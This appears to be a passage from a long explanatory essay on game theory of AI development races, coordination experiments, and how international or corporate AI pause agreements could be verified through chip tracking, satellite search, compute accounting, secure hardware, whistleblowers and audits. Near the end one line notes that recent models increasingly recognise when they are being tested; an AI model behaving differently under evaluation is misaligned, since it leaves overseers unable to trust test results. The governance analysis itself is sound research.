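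Delay weakens this result as well. A firm that has stopped loses ground until its rival notices, and a disaster may strike in the meantime. If the rival takes long enough to notice, neither firm wants to stop first. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. In one example, this happens when the delay averages more than 15 units of time. That is a long delay, because the hazard in the example is 1 per unit of time, so a disaster would usually strike long before the rival noticed. When the delay is shorter than that, both firms stop eventually, but each would rather stop second.

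Faster news can even do harm if the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that the rival may be irrational and never stop. In one of their examples, each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, rational firms can agree to stop at the same moment. At shorter delays that agreement fails, because each does better to keep racing until it hears that the other has stopped. Both then race until disaster, unless the delay is below about 0.56, in which case each does better to stop first and wait for a rational rival to follow.

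But this exception is narrow, because with the same payoffs the problem disappears if each firm believes there is at least a 12 per cent chance that the other is rational.

Information about rivals' capabilities, as opposed to their conduct, also has mixed effects. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to use a dangerous military technology. It finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can change the risk in either direction, because states may discover that they are far apart in the race or that they are close.

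### A last step that nobody can answer

The threat of a response can deter a side from racing only if its rival could still respond afterward. Suppose the first side to race in the repeated dilemma gained a permanent advantage and got 5 in every round. Its total would be 25, against 15 for restraint, so no threat could deter it. People who expect AGI to give its first owner decisive power over everyone else therefore have a strong objection to models in which the race never ends.

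Tan models such a race, in which the first side to deploy AGI takes nearly the whole prize. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, π the chance that the AGI is safe and D the loss to each side from a catastrophe. If the loser gets nothing, then

- the side that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and
- the side that comes second expects −(1 − π)D.

If V = 1, D = 9, π = 0.8 and I = 0.1, deploying first is worth −1.1, which is worse than nobody deploying. But coming second is worth −1.8, so a side that thinks the other is about to deploy will try to deploy first. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this is true the "suicide region". With these values of D, π and I, it runs from about V = 0.13 to V = 2.4.

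Tan expects verification to reduce the pressure to race at first, because a side that can confirm that its rival is far from AGI has time for safety work. But near the end of the race, a side that is behind and can verify that its rival is about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own for fear of losing everything.

Tan makes this argument in words, since the equations compare only the payoffs at the moment of deployment and don't include monitoring. The sprint is still plausible, but it depends on the payoff from the last step. With these numbers, the last step is itself a stag hunt, because a side that deployed alone would lower its payoff from 0 to −1.1. Neither side needs the threat of a response to hold back, but each must still trust the other when trust matters most.

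If the last step is a prisoner's dilemma, restraint fails at the earlier steps too. Both sides can foresee that it will fail at the end, so neither has future restraint to lose at the step before, or at the one before that. Uncertainty about when the end will come can prevent this, provided the end doesn't seem too near. Suppose the discount factor in the repeated dilemma falls from 0.8 to 0.4 because the sides now see a 60 per cent chance that each round will be the last. Mutual restraint is then worth 5 and racing against a side that restrains is worth 5.7, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

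### Sharing the prize

Tan's proposed remedy is a treaty that gives the loser part of the winner's gains. If the loser's share is s, being first is worth (1 − 2s)πV − I more than being second. With equal shares, nobody gains by being first, and the sprint has no purpose. To prevent every deployment that would leave the two sides worse off in total, the share must be at least

s = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

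The required share is 49 per cent in the example and approaches 50 per cent as the catastrophe gets worse, so a token share would not be enough in the cases that matter most.

Tan also suggests a deposit that a developer would forfeit by deploying AGI without a safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice the loss that a catastrophe would inflict on each side. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that much. A smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

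A treaty to share the prize is hard to enforce because the winner would have to share it after the race is over. A winner powerful enough to dominate everyone else could keep everything, and the loser would have no way to respond. The treaty therefore seems most useful when the winner's advantage is large but not decisive, though the threat of a response would then have some force even without it.

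Sharing technology during the race avoids part of this difficulty. *The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology. In their model, the laggard stops pursuing the most powerful technology, and in return the leader keeps sharing other discoveries. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can start racing again. Stafford and Trager argue that promises of money would be less credible, because a leader far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying.

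When the prize is large, such a bargain may work only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather try to overtake the leader, and a leader far ahead does not need a deal. The laggard also has to accept that the leader will take the last step.

### What the models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model and Tan's model each have two players. Tan expects the same result with more players, because a shared catastrophe hurts any two rivals equally, whoever causes it. Extra players complicate the pacing model more seriously, as in Sen's assurance problem.

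Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the hazard and can see how far safety has advanced. Nobody can measure either with any precision today, so rivals with different estimates could again be playing different games.

Tan's basic model likewise gives both sides the same chance of building a safe AGI. In an extension, each side thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, which makes both more eager to deploy first. If each thinks its own system is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe, being first is worth an extra 0.9 when D = 9. That is more than the prize's average value of 0.8 in the earlier example. The extra value grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most worried about disaster could be the most determined to win.

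Finally, the players in these models cannot speed up safety work. In Tan's model, the chance of a safe AGI rises only with time, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, g is fixed. Real developers and governments can spend more on safety research. If that raised g far enough, pacing could become worthwhile even for a firm that doubted its rival. But progress on safety protects every firm, including those that did not pay for it, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

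## Why can restraint fail when everyone prefers it?

According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the hard part of a stag hunt is verification and assurance. The payoffs determine how confident a side must be that its rival will hold back before restraint becomes the better choice.

### The confidence that restraint needs

Let q be one side's estimate of the chance that the other will restrain. On average, restraint is then worth qR + (1 − q)S to that side, and racing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Restraint is the better choice in a stag hunt when q is above

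(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

Here P − S is what a side loses by restraining when the other side races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when the other side restrains. In the threshold model, the formula reduces to (1 − p)W / pD, the expected gain from winning divided by the expected loss from catastrophe.

With W = 1 and D = 9, a side that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent needs 0.8/1.8, or 44 per cent, confidence that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. At a risk of 12 per cent, it needs 0.88/1.08, or 81 per cent. Both cases are stag hunts, but in the second a side may be right to race even if it thinks its rival will probably hold back.

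If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, P − S doubles and R − T stays the same. The confidence needed at a 20 per cent risk then rises from 44 to 62 per cent.

Suppose a side thinks its rival is equally likely to race or to show restraint. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the equilibrium that such a player would choose "risk-dominant". This simple definition applies when both sides have the same payoffs. Mutual restraint is risk-dominant when the needed confidence is below 50 per cent. With W = 1 and D = 9, that happens when p is above 2/11, or about 18 per cent. When p is between 10 and 18 per cent, mutual restraint is still the best outcome for both sides, but racing is the safer choice.

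### More than two developers

Suppose there are five developers, and a single racer spoils restraint for everyone. If the payoffs are otherwise the same, a developer must be 44 per cent confident that all four others will show restraint. If it treats their choices as independent, it must be about 82 per cent confident in each of them, because 0.82 multiplied by itself four times is about 0.44.

| Risk of catastrophe | Confidence needed in a single rival | Confidence needed in each of four rivals |
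|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 95% |
| 15% | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 82% |
| 30% | 26% | 71% |

The last column would be too pessimistic if the rivals' choices had a common cause. If one law bound all four, a developer would need only 44 per cent confidence that the law would hold. This is a reason to involve governments even when every developer would like to restrain itself.

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested a many-player stag hunt and found that group size made a large difference. Seven groups of 14 to 16 students played ten rounds, with each student choosing a number from 1 to 7 in each round. A student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student got $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a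 student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only 10 cents.

No student could gain by choosing a lower number than everyone else, so the game gave them no incentive to cheat. Yet only 31 per cent of the students chose 7 in the first round, and by the tenth round 72 per cent chose 1. When the same two students played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7.

The needed-confidence formula helps to explain the difference. For a student deciding between 7 and 1, R is $1.30, T and P are 70 cents and S is 10 cents, so the needed confidence is 50 per cent. In a pair, the student needs to be 50 per cent confident that the partner will choose 7. In a group of 15, the student needs to be about 95 per cent confident in each of the 14 others.

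Experiments with students playing for about a dollar a round cannot show how often companies or states would cooperate. Companies and states have far more at stake, have dealt with each other for years, and have lawyers and intelligence services to find out what their rivals are doing. They also have internal factions and disagree about the payoffs, whereas the experimenters could give students the payoffs on a sheet of paper. But comparing two groups of students who differ in one respect can still show that the difference matters. The failure of the large groups also shows that people can fail to coordinate without being hostile or greedy. The number of frontier developers is closer to two than to 15, which gives some reason for hope.

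### How small doubts spread

The calculations so far assume that each side knows the other's payoffs. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied two-player games in which each player observes the payoffs with a small error. They proved that as the error shrinks towards zero, only the risk-dominant choice survives.

Suppose, for example, that each side makes its own estimate of p, and that the two estimates usually differ by a fraction of a percentage point. With W = 1 and D = 9, a side with an estimate below 10 per cent races whatever the other does. A side with an estimate just above 10 per cent thinks its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so it sees a nearly even chance that its rival will race. It would hold back only if it were almost certain that its rival would too, so it races as well. The same reasoning then leads a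 side with a slightly higher estimate to race, and so on up to 18 per cent, where a side is willing to hold back even if there is only an even chance that its rival will.

Two sides that both put the risk at 15 per cent will therefore race, although each can be certain that both would prefer to restrain together. This argument doesn't settle what sides above 18 per cent will do. They would be certain to restrain only if a side with a high enough estimate would hold back whatever its rival did. The same reasoning would then apply to successively lower estimates, down to 18 per cent, and every side above that level would restrain.

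Doubts about a rival's motives can do even more damage. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that each decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows how serious the financial, political or moral drawbacks of arming would be for itself, but not for the other. A government that faces small enough drawbacks will arm whatever its rival does.

Suppose each government's cost, c, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8, and the payoffs are R = 0, T = 0.08 − c, P = −c and S = −10. A government with a cost below 0.08 always arms, but the chance of a cost that low is only 1 per cent. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the government most prefers that neither side arm.

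That 1 per cent chance of facing an armed rival is enough to make a government with a cost of 0.15 arm too, because being caught unarmed is so bad. The chance that a government will arm is then about 2 per cent, so governments with slightly higher costs arm as well. The chance rises to 4, 6, 8 and 11 per cent at successive steps and reaches 100 per cent at the fifteenth. Even a government with the highest cost then arms, although it would have held back if it had been just over 20 per cent confident that its rival would do the same. An arms race is the only equilibrium in this example.

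Real leaders are unlikely to follow fifteen steps of this reasoning, and after five steps the chance of arming is still only 8 per cent. The result also requires wide uncertainty about the rival's motives. Suppose each government still has a 1 per cent chance of being one that always arms, but otherwise has a cost of at least 1. The chain then stops immediately, because a government with a cost that high will not arm in response to a 1 per cent chance of facing an armed rival.

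Baliga and Sjöström point out that the chain cannot start if one side's preferences are public knowledge. If a government is known to be reluctant to race, its rival has no reason to arm out of fear, and the government then has little to fear unless the rival is one of the rare governments that always arm. Openness about motives can therefore help even if only one side practises it. This seems relevant to AI, since it is hard to judge from outside how much a foreign leader or competing executive values winning.

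### Is talk enough?

Aumann argued that two sides that both want to restrain cannot reassure each other just by saying so, because a side that means to race would make the same promise. In his example, from *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), R = 9, T = 8, P = 7 and S = 0, and he concluded that an agreement to restrain "conveys no information about what the players will do". Harsanyi had earlier given weight to both risk dominance and the size of the payoffs, but later wrote that Aumann's arguments had persuaded him to rely on risk dominance alone.

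Other economists doubted that talk would be so useless. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, who recognized the strength of Aumann's argument but suspected that players would reach the better outcome anyway. Farrell also thought the argument was much stronger if the player decides what to do before promising anything.

Charness tested both ideas with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them undergraduates. They played ten rounds in anonymous pairs that changed each time. In some sessions, one player in each pair first marked their intended choice on a slip of paper. Three versions of the game were stag hunts, in which the needed confidence ranged from 67 to 88 per cent, and a fourth was a prisoner's dilemma.

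| Game and order of events | Senders who promised to cooperate | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, promise before choosing | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choose before promising | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, promise before choosing | 79% | 2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, only 7 of the 71 players who promised to cooperate did so. The students were willing to break a written promise when they stood to gain, so honesty alone is unlikely to explain their cooperation in the stag hunt.

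When the sender had already chosen, and the receiver knew it, the results varied greatly between groups. In one group of six players, everyone cooperated after every promise to do so, while in another hardly anyone did. Charness's strictest statistical test showed no significant difference between these sessions and those without messages. If the finding carries over to AI, rivals will trust a developer's pledge less if it has already committed itself to its next model than if the decision is still open.

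Two-way promises have had more mixed results. In *Communication in coordination games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) used a stag hunt with R = 1,000, T = P = 800 and S = 0. In the later rounds, both players cooperated in 0 per cent of pairs without messages, 53 per cent when one player sent a message, and 90 per cent when both did. But a player who plays safe gets 800 whatever the other does, so the experiment does not test Aumann's argument.

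Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton did test it, in an experiment that Charness also reports. They gave players a reason to lie by setting T at 900 and P at 700. Players promised to cooperate 81 per cent of the time but cooperated only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without messages. Even when both had promised, they cooperated only half the time. When the experimenters repeated the game in which lying gains nothing, that figure was 96 per cent.

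That comparison is strong evidence that Aumann identified a real problem, although talk still helped. Charness used Clark, Kay and Sefton's payoffs but had only one player send written messages, and both players cooperated in 84 per cent of pairs. He could not tell whether the difference between the two studies came from the form of the messages, their direction or the students who took part. Since AI rivals would presumably all make promises, Clark, Kay and Sefton's weaker result may be more relevant. But Charness notes that people outside the laboratory often have reputations to protect, which should make their promises more credible.

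Baliga and Sjöström show that messages can carry information even when every government wants its rival to stay unarmed. In their solution, the most peaceful governments send a friendly message sincerely, and the most aggressive ones send it to deceive. Those in between send a hostile message because they care most about matching what the rival does, and this message makes the outcome predictable. If both governments send the hostile message, each learns that the other is not among the most aggressive, and neither arms. If only one sends it, both arm.

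Once the governments in between have identified themselves, only those at the two extremes can have sent a friendly message. The resulting gap in the range of possible costs stops the chain of fear. If the most aggressive governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero. But the same game also has an equilibrium in which everybody ignores the messages, and negotiators may find it hard to agree that hostile words are a useful signal.

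Paying to take part may be more convincing than a promise. In a 1993 experiment that Charness describes, van Huyck and colleagues auctioned the right to play a coordination game. Groups then moved strongly towards the best outcome, which they never did without the auction. A player who has paid a high price presumably expects the others to try for the best outcome too. But the auction may have worked partly by selecting players who were already optimistic.

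### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that not knowing where the danger begins could matter more than not knowing how bad a catastrophe would be.

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the rest €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every group member 5 cents, but if the group contributed too few, every member lost money in a "catastrophe". Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding.

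In the basic version, the group needed 150 chips, and falling short cost each member €15. In a second version, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the loss was €15 but the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. In a fourth, both the loss and the number of chips needed were uncertain.

When the students knew how many chips they needed, 18 of 20 groups avoided the catastrophe, and uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. In each of the two groups that failed, one member gave far less than pledged. When the students did not know how many chips they needed, all 20 groups suffered the catastrophe. Sixteen contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at most a one-in-five chance. The average contribution fell from about 15 chips to 8, although the average pledge rose slightly.

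Uncertainty about the threshold turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If a group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine members have given 135, the tenth member's 15 chips decide whether everyone loses €15. But if the threshold may be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the student who gives it. An expensive chip costs that student 95 cents after its 5-cent return, so giving it isn't worthwhile for the student, even though it is for the group, because all ten members benefit.

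With these payoffs, the temptation appears when the range of possible thresholds is wider than 15/0.95, or about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range to test that prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014).

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
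| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. None of the groups in the third row avoided it, though their range was only ten chips wider. The loss was only €15, but the collapse came where the theory predicted, which makes the mechanism more credible than the small stakes alone would suggest.

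AI developers could face a similar temptation. Suppose the next step in capability is worth 1 to the developer that takes it, and each of five developers would lose 9 in a catastrophe. If they all know that the next step leads to catastrophe, none will take it. But if the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the next 20 steps, the developer that takes the next one gains 1 against an expected loss of 9/20, or 0.45. The expected loss to all five developers together is 2.25, so they would be better off if nobody took the step.

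Research would help only if it narrowed the range enough that developers were no longer tempted to take the next step. In this example, narrowing it to 10 possible steps would not be enough, but narrowing it to 8 would. Warning of an uncertain threshold is still better than no warning. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

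When nobody can locate the danger precisely enough, Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing the payoffs by other means, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay outside a treaty. If those restrictions cost a country more than it gains by staying out, it will want to join as long as it expects the others to join.

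## How much verification does restraint need, and what can be checked?

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, information can stop cheating only if it arrives early enough for the other side to start racing again. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out how early it must arrive and how much monitoring that would take.

In Gan's model, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop advancing their AI for 36 months while they continue safety research. The danger is a breakout, in which one side secretly advances while the other keeps to the agreement. Survival is worth 1 to each side, and control over AI is worth another 4. A side that breaks out successfully gets all of that 4; otherwise the two expect to share it equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither side advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI reduces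 a side's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

| Outcome for one side | Payoff |
|---|---|
| R: both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| T: it alone advances | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| P: both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| S: it alone pauses | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides race.

### How a one-in-three chance of detection can deter

A side that discovers a breakout in time gets 0.6 if it stays paused and 1.0 if it restarts, so its threat to restart is credible. Restarting cuts the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0.

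If d is the chance of discovery in time, a breakout is worth 3.2 − 2.2d on average, and keeping the agreement is worth 2.5. Cheating therefore stops paying when d is above

(T − R) / (T − P) = 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent.

At that level a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The monitoring deters cheating anyway because a successful cheat gains only 0.7 over what the agreement already offers, while one who is caught loses 1.5. Governments may find this hard to accept, since cheating would lose on average but would probably succeed. A government that insisted on a breakout having no more than a 10 per cent chance of success would need six times as much monitoring.

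Gan measures monitoring by m, the monthly rate at which it would detect a breakout. Detection counts only if it comes within the response window, the time available to respond before the breakout becomes decisive. The chance of detection within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With a 12-month window, a 32 per cent chance requires a rate of 0.0319 per month, at which a breakout would go undetected for about 31 months on average.

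That is the lower bound on monitoring. There is also an upper bound, because Gan subtracts 27m from each side's payoff for monitoring. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each side than racing before that subtraction, so both would prefer racing if m exceeded 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings per month.

Monitoring between the two bounds turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium. The formula for needed confidence from the previous section shows how much trust the parties would still need at the start of the pause. (The payoffs leave out the cost of monitoring, which each side pays whatever it does next.)

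| Chance of timely detection | R | T | P | S | Confidence needed in the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (lower bound) | 2.5 | 2.50 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.32 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 57% |
| 49% (upper bound) | 2.5 | 2.13 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 36% |

Gan's minimum is therefore enough only for parties that already trust each other completely. More monitoring reduces the need for trust, but at the upper bound it uses up everything the parties gain by cooperating.

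### Why the window shrinks

The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and these run out as the gap closes. Gan treats these 12 months as the time the leader has to respond, and assumes the follower would have the same.

During the pause, both sides' models stay as they are, but their computing power, or compute, doubles every six months. A follower that breaks out later still has to make the same amount of progress, but it has more chips to do so.

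| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 the agreement is no longer worth keeping. The two bounds meet at month 18.9, when the window has fallen to 6.89 months. An inspection system that was good enough at the beginning can also become too slow. If it takes ten months to discover a breakout, there are two months to spare at the start of the pause, but at month 12 the follower would overtake the leader before anyone noticed.

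The agreement lasts longer if the two sides also promise and verify equal effort on safety research. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises R to 2.6 and extends cooperation to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, after which the pause would end before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, there is no agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

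All these dates depend on inputs that Gan chose for illustration. The values assigned to survival and control are not based on evidence, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates, because more compute shortens the catch-up whatever the payoffs are. That matters for proposals such as Plan A, from the research group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would pause for five years.

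Gan also has to assume that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. In the model, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the leader. But even if the leader waits the full 36 months, it is still the first to reach the final milestone, AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A breakout therefore matters only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead.

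A very dangerous race can make monitoring useless. In the scenario behind the model, racing carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. A leader that discovered a breakout would do better to stay paused, as in a game of chicken, so its threat to restart would not deter a breakout. After about six months of safety research, the risk from racing falls enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation can hold from then until month 10.4.

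Gan treats the growth of compute as fixed, but an agreement could limit it. If the follower's stock of chips stopped growing, the window would stop shrinking. Whether that is practical depends on whether inspectors can keep track of chips.

### Counting the chips

Each government would begin by declaring its data centres and the chips in them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could check these declarations immediately by visiting the sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none left. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of that work adds that inspectors could examine chips for tampering. A count shows how much computing a site can do, but not what the chips are computing, and it misses any undeclared site.

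Chips could also report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, and the delay would show roughly where it was. This would spare the owner a visit, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location, so the method probably requires more secure chips than those in use.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Such a limit on production would slow Gan's clock.

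The world already has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner does not establish where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

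### Finding hidden data centres

Countries can already use satellites to search for each other's undeclared sites without permission. The main sign is cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as a site gets smaller. A site's size is usually given as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Much larger buildings |
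| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | A few outdoor condensers on a 12-metre container | Ordinary commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which a program that classifies satellite images recognized every data centre above 10 MW and missed every smaller one. They caution that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

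Electricity records can reveal a site that draws the same heavy load day and night. Inspectors could use these records now if utilities cooperated, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants have much the same pattern of use. The records are also not reliable against a government that is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be hard to hide.

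How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known technique would find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheat would eventually need far more chips to test them. Inspectors therefore have a better chance of catching a large training run than the research that precedes it. That research could still shorten the response window, because better methods allow the same chips to achieve more.

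Scher suggests that inspectors also look for unfamiliar methods in training at known data centres. A government with a small secret laboratory would be tempted to use its discoveries on its largest clusters, which are the ones under inspection.

### Seeing what the chips do

Under compute accounting, a data centre records every job its chips perform. Inspectors re-run a sample of those jobs to see whether the results match, then compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done in the time. The site passes if the unaccounted chip time is too little for a forbidden training run. The method needs a separate cluster that both sides trust not to leak the data. It also needs ways to detect records designed to survive a partial re-run, but researchers have yet to develop them.

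The sensors that would supply the totals raise difficulties too. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides for continuous measurement of power, heat and network traffic at declared sites, which shows how hard the chips are working. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use would reliably distinguish training from permitted work if the operator tried to deceive inspectors. They see more promise in restricting the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could still answer users' questions but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. This would take only minor changes to existing technology.

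A more ambitious proposal would attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could record what the chip does or block forbidden uses, and it could disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of these hardware-enabled guarantees in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

Rivals would still have to trust the device. In *Part III* of a series on the idea, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that the rivals design it together and justify every choice to each other, or that each side supply its own processor, with the chip locking whenever their results differ. Inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. That is well above the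 32 per cent in Gan's example, but a thief might need only one compromised device to copy a powerful model, and the sample would almost certainly miss it.

Estimates of when verification could be ready differ. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. That is longer than the whole pause in Gan's example. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for instance that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an agreement that is needed soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology.

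Some kinds of restraint are also easier to verify than others. Inspectors can confirm that chips are switched off without learning anything about what the chips had been computing, so a pause that shut down hardware would be much easier to verify than pacing. But it would also stop the services people already use and some of the safety research that the pause was for, and those losses would lower R.

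*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, whereas no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will do harm. This is a strong objection to an agreement that permits only "safe" models, but a weaker objection to one that limits the number of chips or the size of training runs, which inspectors can measure physically.

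### Asking the people involved

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and could reveal almost any kind of violation, including a site that satellites would miss. Governments would have to make it worthwhile to speak up. Scher points to an American programme for reporting financial crimes, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For informants abroad, Scher suggests asylum for them and their families.

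Whistleblowing and interviews can both fail against a small, loyal team. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls their effectiveness unclear, because whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. Polygraphs would not resolve this uncertainty, because scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening. Both methods may also become less effective as AI systems do more of the research, because a secret project will then need fewer people who could reveal it.

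Baker and colleagues recommend several largely independent layers of checks, combining secure chips, external sensors and people. Even weak layers can together deter a breakout. If two independent methods each had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a breakout in time, their combined chance would be 36 per cent, above the threshold in Gan's example. The combined chance would be lower if the same precautions could defeat both methods, as they might at a small, remote site with a handful of trusted staff.

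### What rival companies could check

A frontier developer has no intelligence service and no right to enter a competitor's offices. It can test a rival's models only once they are on sale, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long enough delay before release can destroy an agreement. Trager (2025) explains in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* that a developer can examine a system it controls, whereas an outsider has to rely on signals from its operator.

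Competitors would therefore need an intermediary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes third-party assessments of the leading companies' safety and security practices. Scher's list of checks, which he devised for governments enforcing a ban on certain research, suggests what an auditor trusted by several developers could do:

- Auditors could work full-time inside each company, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978.
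- Software could read all the company's code and report only apparent violations, which would protect trade secrets. Somebody would have to make sure that it saw all the code and that nobody had fooled it.
- The company could keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs for auditors to request. This is less intrusive than a resident auditor and gives weaker evidence.
- Five or more employees from different divisions could sign regular statements that no forbidden project exists. This is cheap and possible now, but it would not stop a company that was determined and good at hiding things.
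- Outside testers could look for improvements in a model that its declared computing and research do not explain. They would need access to the model, and recent models are increasingly able to recognize a test.

Developers now give evaluators much narrower access. According to Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, they generally let evaluators question a model but not inspect its training data, algorithms or weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Harack describes how Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined demonstrated a way to go further. All the parties first inspected the code, which then ran on private data from more than one of them without revealing those data to the others. Harack thinks companies and evaluators could use this approach at scale today.

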